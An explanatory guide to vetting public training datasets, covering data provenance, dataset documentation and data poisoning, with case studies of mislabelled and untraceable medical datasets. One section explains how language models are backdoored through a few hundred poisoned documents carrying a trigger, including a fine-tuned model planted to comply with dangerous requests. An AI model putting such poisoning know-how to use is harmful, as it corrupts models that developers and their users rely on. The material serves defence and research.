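# Choosing Trusted Training Datasets: Checking the Origin, Contributors, Labels and Class Balance of Public Data

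## What can go wrong with a public dataset

A training dataset is a collection of examples used to teach a computer program a task. Training adjusts the program until its answers fit the examples, and the trained program is called a model. Most developers download at least some of their examples from datasets that universities, companies, volunteers or strangers have put online, usually for free. The model reflects whatever those datasets contain, including errors. Developers therefore have to decide whether to trust a dataset before training on it, which requires knowing who could have altered the data and what an alteration would do.

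Suppose a small firm wants to keep spam out of its staff's inboxes. It downloads 50,000 old emails, each tagged "spam" or "legitimate". Each email is called a record, its tag is a label, and the two categories are classes. Training software, not a person, searches the records for patterns that separate the classes, such as certain phrases, links or sender addresses. Because the software has no other information about what spam is, if 2,000 ordinary newsletters are labelled "spam", the filter will learn to block newsletters. This will happen whether the person who labelled them was tired, misread the instructions or wanted to block a competitor's newsletter.

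### Who handles the data

Several people have handled those emails before the firm sees them. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) divides the people and organisations that control data into creators, aggregators, hosts and users, and counts labelling as part of the creator's work. For a labelled dataset, it helps to treat the annotator (the person or program that assigns the labels) separately, because someone paid to label emails has usually never met the people who wrote them.

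The creators of the spam dataset are the senders of its 50,000 emails, including spammers. A creator decides what a record contains but seldom how someone else labels it. An annotator can change a label from "spam" to "legitimate" but doesn't normally change the email's text. The aggregator chooses which records to include, and can shift the class balance or leave out a whole type of email without changing any record. The host stores and distributes the files, so the host, or an intruder on its servers, can replace anything, including the labels. The user is the firm, which also changes the data when it removes duplicates, converts formats or merges two datasets, and can damage the data in the process.

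One organisation may fill all of these roles. Sheh and Geappen point out that when a single group collects images, labels them and puts them on its own website, the origin of the data and the responsibility for it are clear. In datasets drawn from the whole web, different parties fill the roles. The aggregator may publish only links, and the hosts may be social media platforms, code archives or online encyclopedias. Neither the hosts nor the creators necessarily know that their material is in a dataset. A user at the end of this chain has little chance of noticing a change made near the beginning.

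### Five kinds of public dataset

How many people can alter a dataset depends largely on how its makers assembled it. Public datasets fall into five kinds on that basis.

| Kind of dataset | What the user downloads | Who can change the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed curated release | A finished set of files that a named team collected and checked | The team, by publishing a new version, and the host |
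| List of web links | Addresses of images or pages, which the user then fetches | Whoever controls each address on the day of the download |
| Snapshot of a crowd-edited site | A copy of a site such as Wikipedia as it stood at one moment | Anyone who could edit the site before the copy |
| Web crawl | Text that a program gathered from a very large number of websites | Anyone who can publish, or comment, on a page the program visits |
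| User upload to a repository | Files that an account holder placed on a sharing site | The account holder, and anyone with access to the account |

Fewer people can change a fixed release than the other kinds of dataset, but it is not necessarily more accurate. The people who curate link lists or collect snapshots do not control the data in them, a weakness that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes in guidance it wrote with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. A web address can pass to a new owner after the list is published, and a bad edit can last just long enough to enter a snapshot. One kind of dataset can also contain another. An upload to a repository may be a filtered copy of a web crawl, so both the uploader and anyone who wrote on the original pages could have changed it.

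*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much of a web crawl strangers can add text to. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language models learn from, and found reader comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planted comments on stored copies of the pages rather than on the live web. About 72% of the comments remained after the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to discard poor material. Multiplying the three figures suggests that planted comments could enter training data through about 0.13% of all pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus, which is 0.067%. Exposure varies a good deal even within one page, and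 the same calculation all but ruled out advertisements as a route because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

### Honest error and poisoning

Third-party data can be inaccurate by accident or by design, according to the joint guidance. Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. Intent does not show in a record, so a newsletter labeled "spam" looks the same whether the label was a mistake or an attack.

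Patterns across many records help somewhat in telling honest mistakes from deliberate tampering. Honest mistakes are often scattered, and the correct records around them then dilute their effect. But they can also be consistent, as when an annotator misreads the instructions and marks every newsletter as spam, so a consistent pattern doesn't prove malice. The distinction still matters when deciding what to do with the dataset, because a careless annotator's errors are limited to the records that annotator labeled. Someone who planted one group of records may have planted others, and had good reason to make them hard to find.

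The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning mainly by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy until the model is unusable. Spam filters were among the first targets researchers studied. One team designed training emails that made a filter reject legitimate mail. Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice because ordinary measures of accuracy drop. It can also be hard to carry out, since an attacker who only swaps labels may have to control a large percentage of the data.

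Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a small number of chosen inputs. The firm's filter might let through fraudulent invoices from one sender while handling all other mail correctly. A test on a few thousand ordinary emails would probably include none of those invoices, so the filter would pass. NIST calls targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. If the firm's filter had a backdoor, any message containing the trigger would reach the inbox, regardless of its sender or other content. Without the trigger, the filter would work normally. A backdoor is more flexible than an attack on one sender's mail because the attacker does not have to decide in advance which messages to favour.

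Clean-label poison cuts across these categories, because the term describes what the planted samples look like and not what they are for. Their labels look correct to a human reviewer. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a scanning service but antivirus software or some other outside method assigns the label. The attacker controls the content and nothing else. Clean-label backdoors typically need more samples than those where the attacker can also change labels, but NIST considers the scenario more realistic. For anyone reviewing a dataset the consequence is awkward: checking every label and finding every label right would not rule poisoning out. (Methods that look for planted samples by other means exist, with limits of their own.)

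### Why a tiny share of bad data can matter

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, perhaps 0.1%, to poison a model. For a large language model, that is an enormous amount of text, so bigger datasets seemed safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which is about 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also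 trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The planted behaviour was harmless. A model was meant to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. Anthropic says it chose this behaviour because the outcome is easy to measure and appears without further training. The researchers measured it using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the writing was visibly degraded.

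The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. At 250 documents, the smallest model took longest to learn the behaviour and showed the weakest effect, though results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart at 500.

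The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. If an attacker had needed a fixed share of the text, as the older view assumed, a share such as 0.1% would have required 260 million tokens for the larger model, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

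Part of the explanation may be, as Souly and colleagues suggest, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another, simpler reason is that a trigger normally appears very little in the rest of the data, so even billions of clean tokens contain little that would counteract the planted documents. Those documents may be a minute fraction of the dataset, but they contain nearly all of its examples of the trigger, and those examples are consistent.

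Even a small share of bad data can do harm if an attacker chose it. If a publisher could guarantee that 99.99% of a dataset's records were sound, a dataset of ten million records could still contain 1,000 bad ones. That guarantee would be excellent for honest errors, but it would offer very little protection against someone who chose those 1,000 records with care. Larger datasets are at greater risk because they usually draw on more sources that outsiders can tamper with, while an attacker still needs to plant only about the same number of records, which are then harder to find.

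The firm with the spam filter is not training a language model from scratch, so another part of the study is closer to its situation. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model. This time the planted behaviour was harmful, as the model was meant to comply with dangerous requests, but only when the trigger was present. Again the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

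A reviewer could not use 250 poisoned documents as a threshold, because that figure applies to one behaviour and one way of planting it. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to slant how a different model treated chosen phrases. The largest model in their own study is also far smaller than the largest in use today. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds at greater scale or for more complicated behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research found harder to plant than gibberish. In a further experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

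The study also left open whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Two papers from 2026 reached different results. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a planted behaviour survived ordinary later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and survived better in the larger ones. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger, and found that later training weakened it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model ten times its size kept less than 15%. The results may differ because later training repeatedly affects a general preference but never includes the trigger for a backdoor. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

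Anthropic also argues, in mitigation, that attackers have more difficulty getting any of their documents into a developer's training data than producing the number they need. This is plausible for a large company that filters a web crawl, but much less so for a dataset that a stranger uploaded to a repository, because the uploader wrote, chose or could have edited every record.

### Who has a motive, and what has happened so far

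The obvious motives for manipulating training data are criminal and commercial. A spammer gains from a filter that lets spam through, and a seller gains from a model that recommends the seller's product. States have an interest too. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?*, a Polish news report from 2026, quotes the disinformation researcher Mateusz Łabuz on "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with near-identical false stories so that AI systems pick them up. According to Łabuz, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that around the turn of 2025 popular models repeated claims from the Russian Pravda network in up to 33% of cases.

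Protest is a newer motive for corrupting training data. In January 2026 a project named Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to corrupted material in their pages for the programs that gather training data to find. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to a source who spoke to The Register, the project's members work for major US AI companies. Nobody has shown how many sites took part or whether the material harmed any model, and AI companies may be able to filter it out.

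Other protesters care more about protecting their own work than harming anyone's model. SoylentNews' repost of the essay *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* describes Glaze and Nightshade, tools that artists use to alter their images and spoil them as training data, and compares data poisoning with older forms of sabotage in labour disputes. The law is unsettled, but the essay suggests that individuals who poison data might face penalties under US or UK computer misuse laws, while the EU's AI Act requires developers to prevent and detect poisoning. The essay also claims that 250 documents could compromise models "of any size", which goes well beyond what Souly and colleagues showed.

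Web pages corrupted in protest against large AI companies also affect other people who train models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of this collateral damage. A university's crawler can collect the same corrupted page as a large company's, and the university probably has fewer people to filter it out.

The movement's best-known success involved an AI search summary and was not poisoning in the strict sense. In the summer of 2026, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies. The story apparently came from a Reddit forum whose members post invented news for AI systems to find. One such forum had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Search summaries are based on web pages read when someone asks a question. The episode shows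 that a false page can produce a false summary, but there is no evidence that it altered any model's training, so the headline's "lobotomising" is an overstatement.

Few attacks on training have been documented, and NIST lists three. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let other malicious mail through. In the third case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused the scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from new material after release, so the attackers could watch the results and adjust. None of the cases involved a downloadable dataset that one party poisoned and others then trained on. NIST says attacks are scarce because it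 is difficult to gain control over someone else's training process, though it also notes that an attacker with little money could control part of some public datasets. The short list is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor that works as intended has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

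## Tracing where the data came from

The provenance of a dataset is the documented history of who collected the records, when, where, how and why, and what anyone has changed since. A developer can use it to see who had a chance to alter the data, by mistake or on purpose, and to find an earlier version to compare with the downloaded copy. Without this history, a developer may not know whether the records describe real emails or real patients. Even a complete history cannot prove that every record is right or that nobody planted any of them.

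### Following each copy back

Tracing starts with the exact copy that the developer intends to use. The developer records its web address, the account that uploaded it, its version and the download date. Researchers sometimes omit even the dataset's name, as in 16 of the 213 studies covered by *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*.

The developer then looks for the source of that copy. The uploader may cite a paper or link to an older page. If not, the developer can search for the number of records, the column names and any unusual values, since people who re-upload a table may rename it but seldom change every number in it. When hundreds of rows in two files match on several columns, one file almost certainly derives from the other, or both derive from a third. The developer repeats the search from each older copy until it leads to a release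 by the people who collected the records, noting what changed at each step, such as dropped records, recoded values or a merger with another dataset. The oldest upload on one platform is not necessarily the first release, because the data may have circulated elsewhere for years.

In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) traced the origin of one of the most popular practice datasets in machine learning and found a mistake at least 36 years old. The Heart Disease data, held in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, come from four medical centres and date from the 1980s. One column records each patient's type of chest pain as a number from 1 to 4. According to UCI's documentation, 1 means typical angina, the classic pain of heart disease, and 4 means no symptoms. By those labels, 72.9% of patients without symptoms at the Cleveland centre had heart disease, compared with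 30.4% of those with typical angina, the opposite of what cardiologists expect.

The original Cleveland study, published in the 1980s, gives the percentage of patients with each type of pain, by sex and by whether they had heart disease. Pattabhi compared these 16 percentages with the UCI file. None matched the documented meanings of the codes. When Pattabhi reversed the codes, 15 matched, and the sixteenth was a percentage that no whole number of patients could produce. Pattabhi used the raw records for the other three centres, where 93–96% of the patients with code 4 had all three classic features of angina. The patients' data were sound, but someone had listed the codes' meanings in reverse order in 1990 or earlier.

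The mistake then spread with the copies. Two Kaggle versions that spell out the categories repeat it, and people have downloaded them about 400,000 times in total. Another Kaggle version, with 386,000 downloads, has different faults. Its 1,025 rows contain only 302 different patients, and the column that shows who has heart disease is reversed. A developer who knew only this version would think the dataset was more than three times its real size, and could easily test a model on patients who were also in its training data.

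Nothing suggests that anyone did this on purpose. Accuracy tests would not have exposed the chest-pain error either, because most models learn the same pattern whatever the categories are called. Pattabhi found that the wrong names made almost no difference to the accuracy of conventional models, but language models that read the names as words did worse. Pattabhi scored three language models on how well they ranked sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models were given only age, sex and type of pain, the wrong names lowered their scores by between 0.12 and 0.33. The scores fell much less when the models were given all 13 columns.

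### When copies merge

Tracing data becomes harder once people combine datasets. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered about 565,000 3D medical scans from 1,034 public datasets. They computed a short code from each scan's appearance, so that near-identical scans got similar codes. They found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs involving 65,000 scans.

Some of the overlap comes from datasets with more than one name. A set of liver scans called LiTS overlaps with another called MSD03. LiTS also went into two larger collections, AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, and a third, AbdomenAtlas 1.1, later incorporated both. A model trained on one of these collections and tested on another will get an inflated score, because some of the test scans were in its training data. Kirchhoff and colleagues also list 12 earlier collections. They rate the documentation of origin as limited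 for ten, and for the other two it consists of filenames.

The 118,000 pairs are a minimum, since comparing images cannot find every duplicate. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore want people who merge datasets to record the sources, known overlaps and any removed duplicates at the time. They propose a short machine-readable form for this record, called MAP. This seems right, because the person merging the datasets already has the information and a later user would have to reconstruct it.

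Licence terms also get lost when datasets are repackaged. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that licences on popular hosting sites were missing more than 70% of the time and wrong more than 50% of the time. In a later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, fewer than a third had restrictive licences, although over 80% of the underlying material carried non-commercial restrictions. If a host's page has the licence wrong, a developer has little reason to trust the same page about who collected the data, even though the error does not make the records themselves false.

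Web crawls and lists of links have no single collector, so the developer instead traces which crawl or list the data came from, its month, and which filters the aggregator applied. Most of the people who wrote the individual pages will stay unknown. The developer should treat this as a gap in the data's history and not assume the aggregator has vouched for those writers.

### What counts as evidence

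At the first release, the developer tries to answer the provenance questions from documents that someone other than the uploader can confirm.

| Question | What the developer needs to find | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Who collected the records? | A named team or organisation | A paper by that team, or a reply from the organisation |
| When? | The first and last dates of collection | The study plan, the paper or a dated first release |
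| Where? | Named sites, or the websites or crawl | An ethics approval that lists the sites, or the sites themselves |
| How? | The instrument or software, the rules for including records, and the method of labelling | The methods section of the paper, or the raw files |
| Why? | The original purpose | The study plan or a funder's record |
| What has changed since? | Every later edit, merger and removal | Version notes, and a comparison with the original |

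The names of a hospital and an ethics committee in a dataset's description are valuable mainly because they can be checked. An uploader can type in any hospital's name, but the hospital can say whether it took part, and the committee can say whether it approved the study. A named instrument also allows a check, because the values in the file should fall within its range and precision. Documents written close to the time of collection are usually more reliable than later summaries. For example, UCI is a respected host, but its summary of the chest-pain codes was wrong.

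You cannot answer these questions from download counts or other users' descriptions of a dataset. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes finding three papers by the same two authors that used a dataset Wolsink and colleagues had published. The papers were about detecting deception from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and described several EEG channels in the data. Wolsink's team had measured skin conductance and breathing, but not EEG. A reader who checked only the three papers would have seen that they agreed and still been misled about the data. After Wolsink's team complained, a journal decided within three days to retract the two papers it had published.

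Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor at Oxford, had a similar experience, according to Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026). A journal asked her to review a paper that used brain scans she had put online four years earlier. The paper's description of the dataset did not match what her team had done. In both cases, someone who had collected the data happened to see the paper, a safeguard that is lost when nobody knows who collected the data.

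### The stroke and diabetes datasets

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, was looking for data to build medical prediction models when he came across Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload a dataset. He tried to find out where its health datasets came from but found no information. The resulting study, *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026), examines two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and describes in detail what happens when researchers do not trace their data.

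The stroke table has 5,110 records, with details such as body mass index, smoking and marital status. The diabetes table supposedly covers 100,000 people. ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian news report that draws on *Nature*, says that the uploader of the stroke table, a data scientist in Spain, called the source confidential. The uploader of the diabetes table, a data engineer in India, declined to name a source, citing privacy rules.

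Gibson and colleagues judged both tables against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers on medical prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists all 27 main items, several of which concern provenance. Researchers should give the source of the data, how well it represents the patients concerned, when collection started and ended, and the number and location of the centres. They should also explain who was eligible, how they prepared and checked the data, and how they handled missing values. The hosts of the Code & Cure podcast episode *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model* name source, dates, setting, preparation, outcome and missing values among the nine items that Gibson and colleagues used.

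Both tables scored zero out of nine, according to a statement from QUT (2026), Gibson's university. Collins and colleagues warn that their checklist measures reporting, not quality, so a zero shows that documentation is missing but doesn't show that the patients are invented. The tables' contents raise that suspicion, because they include thousands of duplicated observations and very few missing values, whereas real patients skip appointments and clinics lose forms. The diabetes table has only 18 different blood sugar values for 100,000 people. Either generating the records with a program or heavily processing real ones could explain all of this. Gibson and colleagues concluded that they could not verify that either table was authentic and that nobody should use them for research or practice.

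The team found that 125 published studies had already built prediction models from the two tables (an earlier version of the work counted 124). Of these, 104 were on stroke and 21 on diabetes, according to ERR Novaator. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that the studies came from 32 countries, and that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. Researchers had built another 11 into apps or other tools, including two stroke risk calculators that are still online.

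Evidence of clinical use probably varies in strength. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* mentions one paper whose authors said a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, and another whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. These are the authors' own statements, and nobody has documented harm to a patient.

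Some authors tried to say where the stroke data came from, but their answers conflict. Two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh. Others credited clinical volunteers, health organisations including the WHO, or electronic records held by the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) combined several of these answers in one paragraph of *Predictive modelling and identification of key risk factors for stroke*. They wrote that McKinsey created the dataset, that its source was confidential and that the patients lived in Bangladesh. They also wrote that the full dataset had 29,072 records, of which 30% were public. That would be about 8,700 records, but the public table has 5,110.

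Adrian Barnett, a statistician who worked on the study, told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying". Some may have been, but others may have copied a claim from an earlier paper without checking it, which would produce the same contradictions. The distinction makes little difference to a developer tracing the data, because no account of its origin comes with a document that anyone could confirm.

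### Retractions and Kaggle's reply

QUT counted seven retractions by July 2026. At least four were in the journal *Scientific Reports*, which published a *Retraction Note* for each of the papers by El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues (2026), Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) and Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues (2026). The editors explained each retraction in much the same way, saying that they no longer had confidence in the results because nobody could confirm where the data came from. They did not accuse any author of fabricating data. Of the 19 authors on the four notices, two agreed with the retraction, 11 disagreed and six did not reply.

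The stroke table is still online. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its community to report where data come from, and that neither table breaks its terms of service. It called synthetic data, which are records generated by a program, "entirely legitimate" on the site, but said such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not primary evidence in medical research or decisions. When Gibson complained, a representative said Kaggle was working on ways to make synthetic data easier to recognise.

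Kaggle's answer is reasonable, because a site with more than 550,000 datasets cannot interview every uploader and Kaggle did not write the 125 papers. But by that answer, nobody at Kaggle has checked a dataset's origin before it appears there, and developers should remember this when reading any dataset page on the site. Complaints about quality may not lead Kaggle to remove a dataset. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes how Kaggle removed a separate collection of stroke images only after a journal complained about copyright.

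Datasets from the same uploader can also differ in how traceable they are. The account that posted the stroke table also posted a popular copy of the heart disease data, and Pattabhi could match that copy's rows to UCI's files. A developer who traced one of these datasets would have learned nothing about where the other came from.

### The "widely adopted" defence

Researchers who use an untraceable dataset often point out that many others use it. Naeem Ramzan, one of Hassan's co-authors, answered criticism of their paper by citing 25 other articles based on the same data. *Unlocking stroke prediction*, by Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues, said the study needed no ethical approval because the stroke table was a "well-known secondary dataset". In July 2026 another preprint called the table "widely adopted" and said more than 100 articles had used it. That figure came from Barnett's team, which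 had published the count as a warning.

Popularity is weak evidence for a dataset if new users don't recheck its origin, and the heart disease data suggest that they rarely do. Pattabhi randomly sampled 150 papers that used an explanation method on those data and could read 124 of them. None had noticed that the chest-pain codes were reversed. Of the 32 that said whether a type of chest pain raised or lowered risk, 22 repeated the error, and nine of those gave a medical reason for the incorrect result. One paper acknowledged that the result "may seem counterintuitive" and then explained why patients without symptoms were the most severe cases.

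Each citation also makes the next one easier. The stroke and diabetes models appear in 86 review articles, which Barnett calls a "laundering effect", since few readers of a review look at the original data. Whole fields can depend on very few sources. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that 60 of them used a single 400-case dataset or a direct copy of it. Agreement among those 60 would be weak support for any medical finding, because they all studied the same 400 cases.

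This defence has some merit. Popular datasets do attract critics, and both Gibson and Pattabhi chose theirs because so many people used them. A shared dataset also lets researchers compare methods on equal terms. M. Karpagam, a co-author of a paper that *Scientific Reports* retracted, told reporters that developers often use public data to test their algorithms, and that the team had not intended to draw clinical conclusions. Testing algorithms is a fair use of data of unknown origin, provided the paper is clear about it, but most of the 125 papers also made practical recommendations. A developer who meets this defence can ask whether any earlier user traced the data to a first release, and then read that user's evidence.

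### Documentation formats

Several standard formats exist for recording provenance. They differ mostly in who fills them in.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues advised against automating the answers because they wanted creators to think through the questions. Missing answers are also informative, because someone who only re-uploaded the data will be unable to answer most of the questions.

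Croissant is a standard format for describing a dataset's files, columns and licence so that software can find and load the data. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, released it in 2024. Kaggle, Hugging Face (the largest site for sharing models and datasets) and OpenML generate the Croissant file automatically from what the uploader entered. An optional extension has fields for how people collected and labelled the data. In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring a Croissant file with new datasets. These files make datasets easier to find and compare, but a file can meet the technical standard without including any information about which patients, if any, the records describe.

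The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its Data Provenance Standards for data that passes between businesses. The supplier states who issued the dataset, which earlier sources it draws on, when and how the data was generated, where the records of consent are, and what the recipient may use the data for. The alliance published version 1.0 in 2024, and in 2025 the standards body OASIS set up a committee to develop the work further. A buyer can write these fields into a contract and hold the supplier to them, but someone downloading a free file from a stranger can't.

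Such records tend to be more complete for popular datasets. Xinyu Yang and colleagues examined 7,433 dataset pages on Hugging Face in 2024 and found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in every section the site suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The study measured only whether sections were filled in, so a complete page may still contain claims that nobody has confirmed.

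*VIDS* (2026), a proposal for a medical imaging standard, scored four well-known public datasets against its own requirements, and they averaged 8% on provenance. That figure somewhat exaggerates how little developers can find out. The original paper for LIDC-IDRI, one of the four, describes the labelling procedure, but *VIDS* gives credit for machine-readable details of each individual label.

Rules on data provenance may become stricter. In *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, Dominy argues for enforced provenance systems after a Kaggle collection of children's photographs was used in autism research. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to account for where their data came from and how it was collected, though these duties will apply no earlier than December 2027, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review,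 July 2026). Until then, developers will mostly rely on what uploaders choose to disclose. Even a complete form comes from an interested party and needs checking against the same outside documents as any other claim.

### When the origin stays unknown

Some searches end at an anonymous upload or a "confidential" source. The developer should first ask the uploader and any institution the uploader names where the data came from, and then look for a similar dataset whose origin can be verified. If neither works, the next step depends on what could go wrong if the dataset is used.

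An unknown origin matters little when a dataset is used for teaching or practice, as long as nobody puts the resulting model to use. The same is true when researchers compare methods, if they say what they don't know about the data. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, a paper from October 2026, is a good example. It states that the source of its 1,000 records is unknown. They could have come from real patients, from a program imitating real data, or from a program alone, so the paper treats them only as a benchmark. Its results therefore support conclusions about the method's performance on that file, but not about patients.

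For an ordinary product such as the spam filter, an untraceable dataset might be acceptable as a supplement to data the firm can vouch for. The firm should test the filter on its own mail, because test data taken from the downloaded file would share any faults in the rest of it. This would catch many accidental errors but probably not a backdoor, which spammers would have good reason to plant.

Data of unknown origin should not be the foundation of a model that will influence medical treatment or similarly serious decisions, such as those in credit or policing. Gibson and colleagues say that models based solely on inauthentic or unreliable data should never directly inform patient care. High accuracy does not remove this concern, because if a program invented both the training and test records, a model can score very well by learning that program's rules.

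Synthetic data can be a sensible choice, for instance when privacy law prevents a hospital from releasing real records. But its creator has to declare it both on the dataset's page and inside the files, because people often copy the files without the page. The creator should name the program and version that generated the records, and any real dataset they were based on, since its origin needs tracing too. The creator should also state which relationships in the real data they tried to preserve and which uses the records are unfit for. If a dataset mixes real and synthetic records, a column should mark which is which so that later users can separate them. If the creator of the diabetes table did generate it with a program, one sentence saying so would have warned the researchers behind 21 studies.

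## Checking who can contribute, who maintains the dataset and who stands behind it

Tracing a dataset to its first release shows who started it, but many datasets keep changing afterwards. Volunteers add records, hired workers relabel them, and founders hand the project to someone new. Before relying on the data, a developer needs to know who can change it now and whether anyone would notice a bad change.

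### Reading the contribution policy

A contribution policy is the set of rules on who may add to or edit a dataset, and what review a change gets before release. Some projects publish theirs on one page. For others, the developer has to piece it together from help pages, forum posts and the settings of the hosting site. Five questions cover most of what matters:

- Who may add or edit records?
- Does anyone check who the contributors are?
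- Who reviews a change, and what do they look for?
- How long does a change wait before it reaches people who download the data?
- Can outsiders see the history of changes, and can the project undo them?

On Wikipedia, anyone can edit most pages, and the edit appears at once. Other volunteers may review it afterwards. Under Wikipedia's protection policy, administrators can restrict a page that vandals keep attacking, but generally not in advance. The mildest restriction holds back newcomers' edits until an experienced volunteer approves them, typically within several hours. Semi-protection stops casual vandals by shutting out accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits, but a patient vandal can soon meet both requirements. A stricter level requires an account to be at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits, but it covers only about 14,000 pages.

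Wikipedia doesn't check identities. Since November 2025, anyone who edits the English version without registering gets a temporary account. According to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, the account hides the editor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) from the public and expires after 90 days. Administrators and approved volunteers can still look up the address for 90 days after each edit. Every edit stays in the page's public history and other editors can reverse it, but a bad edit made just before someone takes a snapshot may still end up in a dataset.

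In Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech run by the Mozilla Foundation, volunteers record themselves reading sentences, and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches its sentence. Neither task requires an account, according to Mozilla's help page. According to the Common Voice site, logged-in users can submit up to 1,000 new sentences at once, and two people must approve each sentence. A clip counts as validated once it has at least two votes and more votes for it than against it, according to project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

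According to those notes, Mozilla releases every clip, whatever the votes, and removes one only when a user asks. The votes only determine which list a clip appears in. According to Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the English release of March 2026 has 2.57 million clips, of which volunteers had validated 73% and rejected 12%, with the other 15% still undecided. A developer who trains on the whole download therefore includes more than 300,000 rejected clips.

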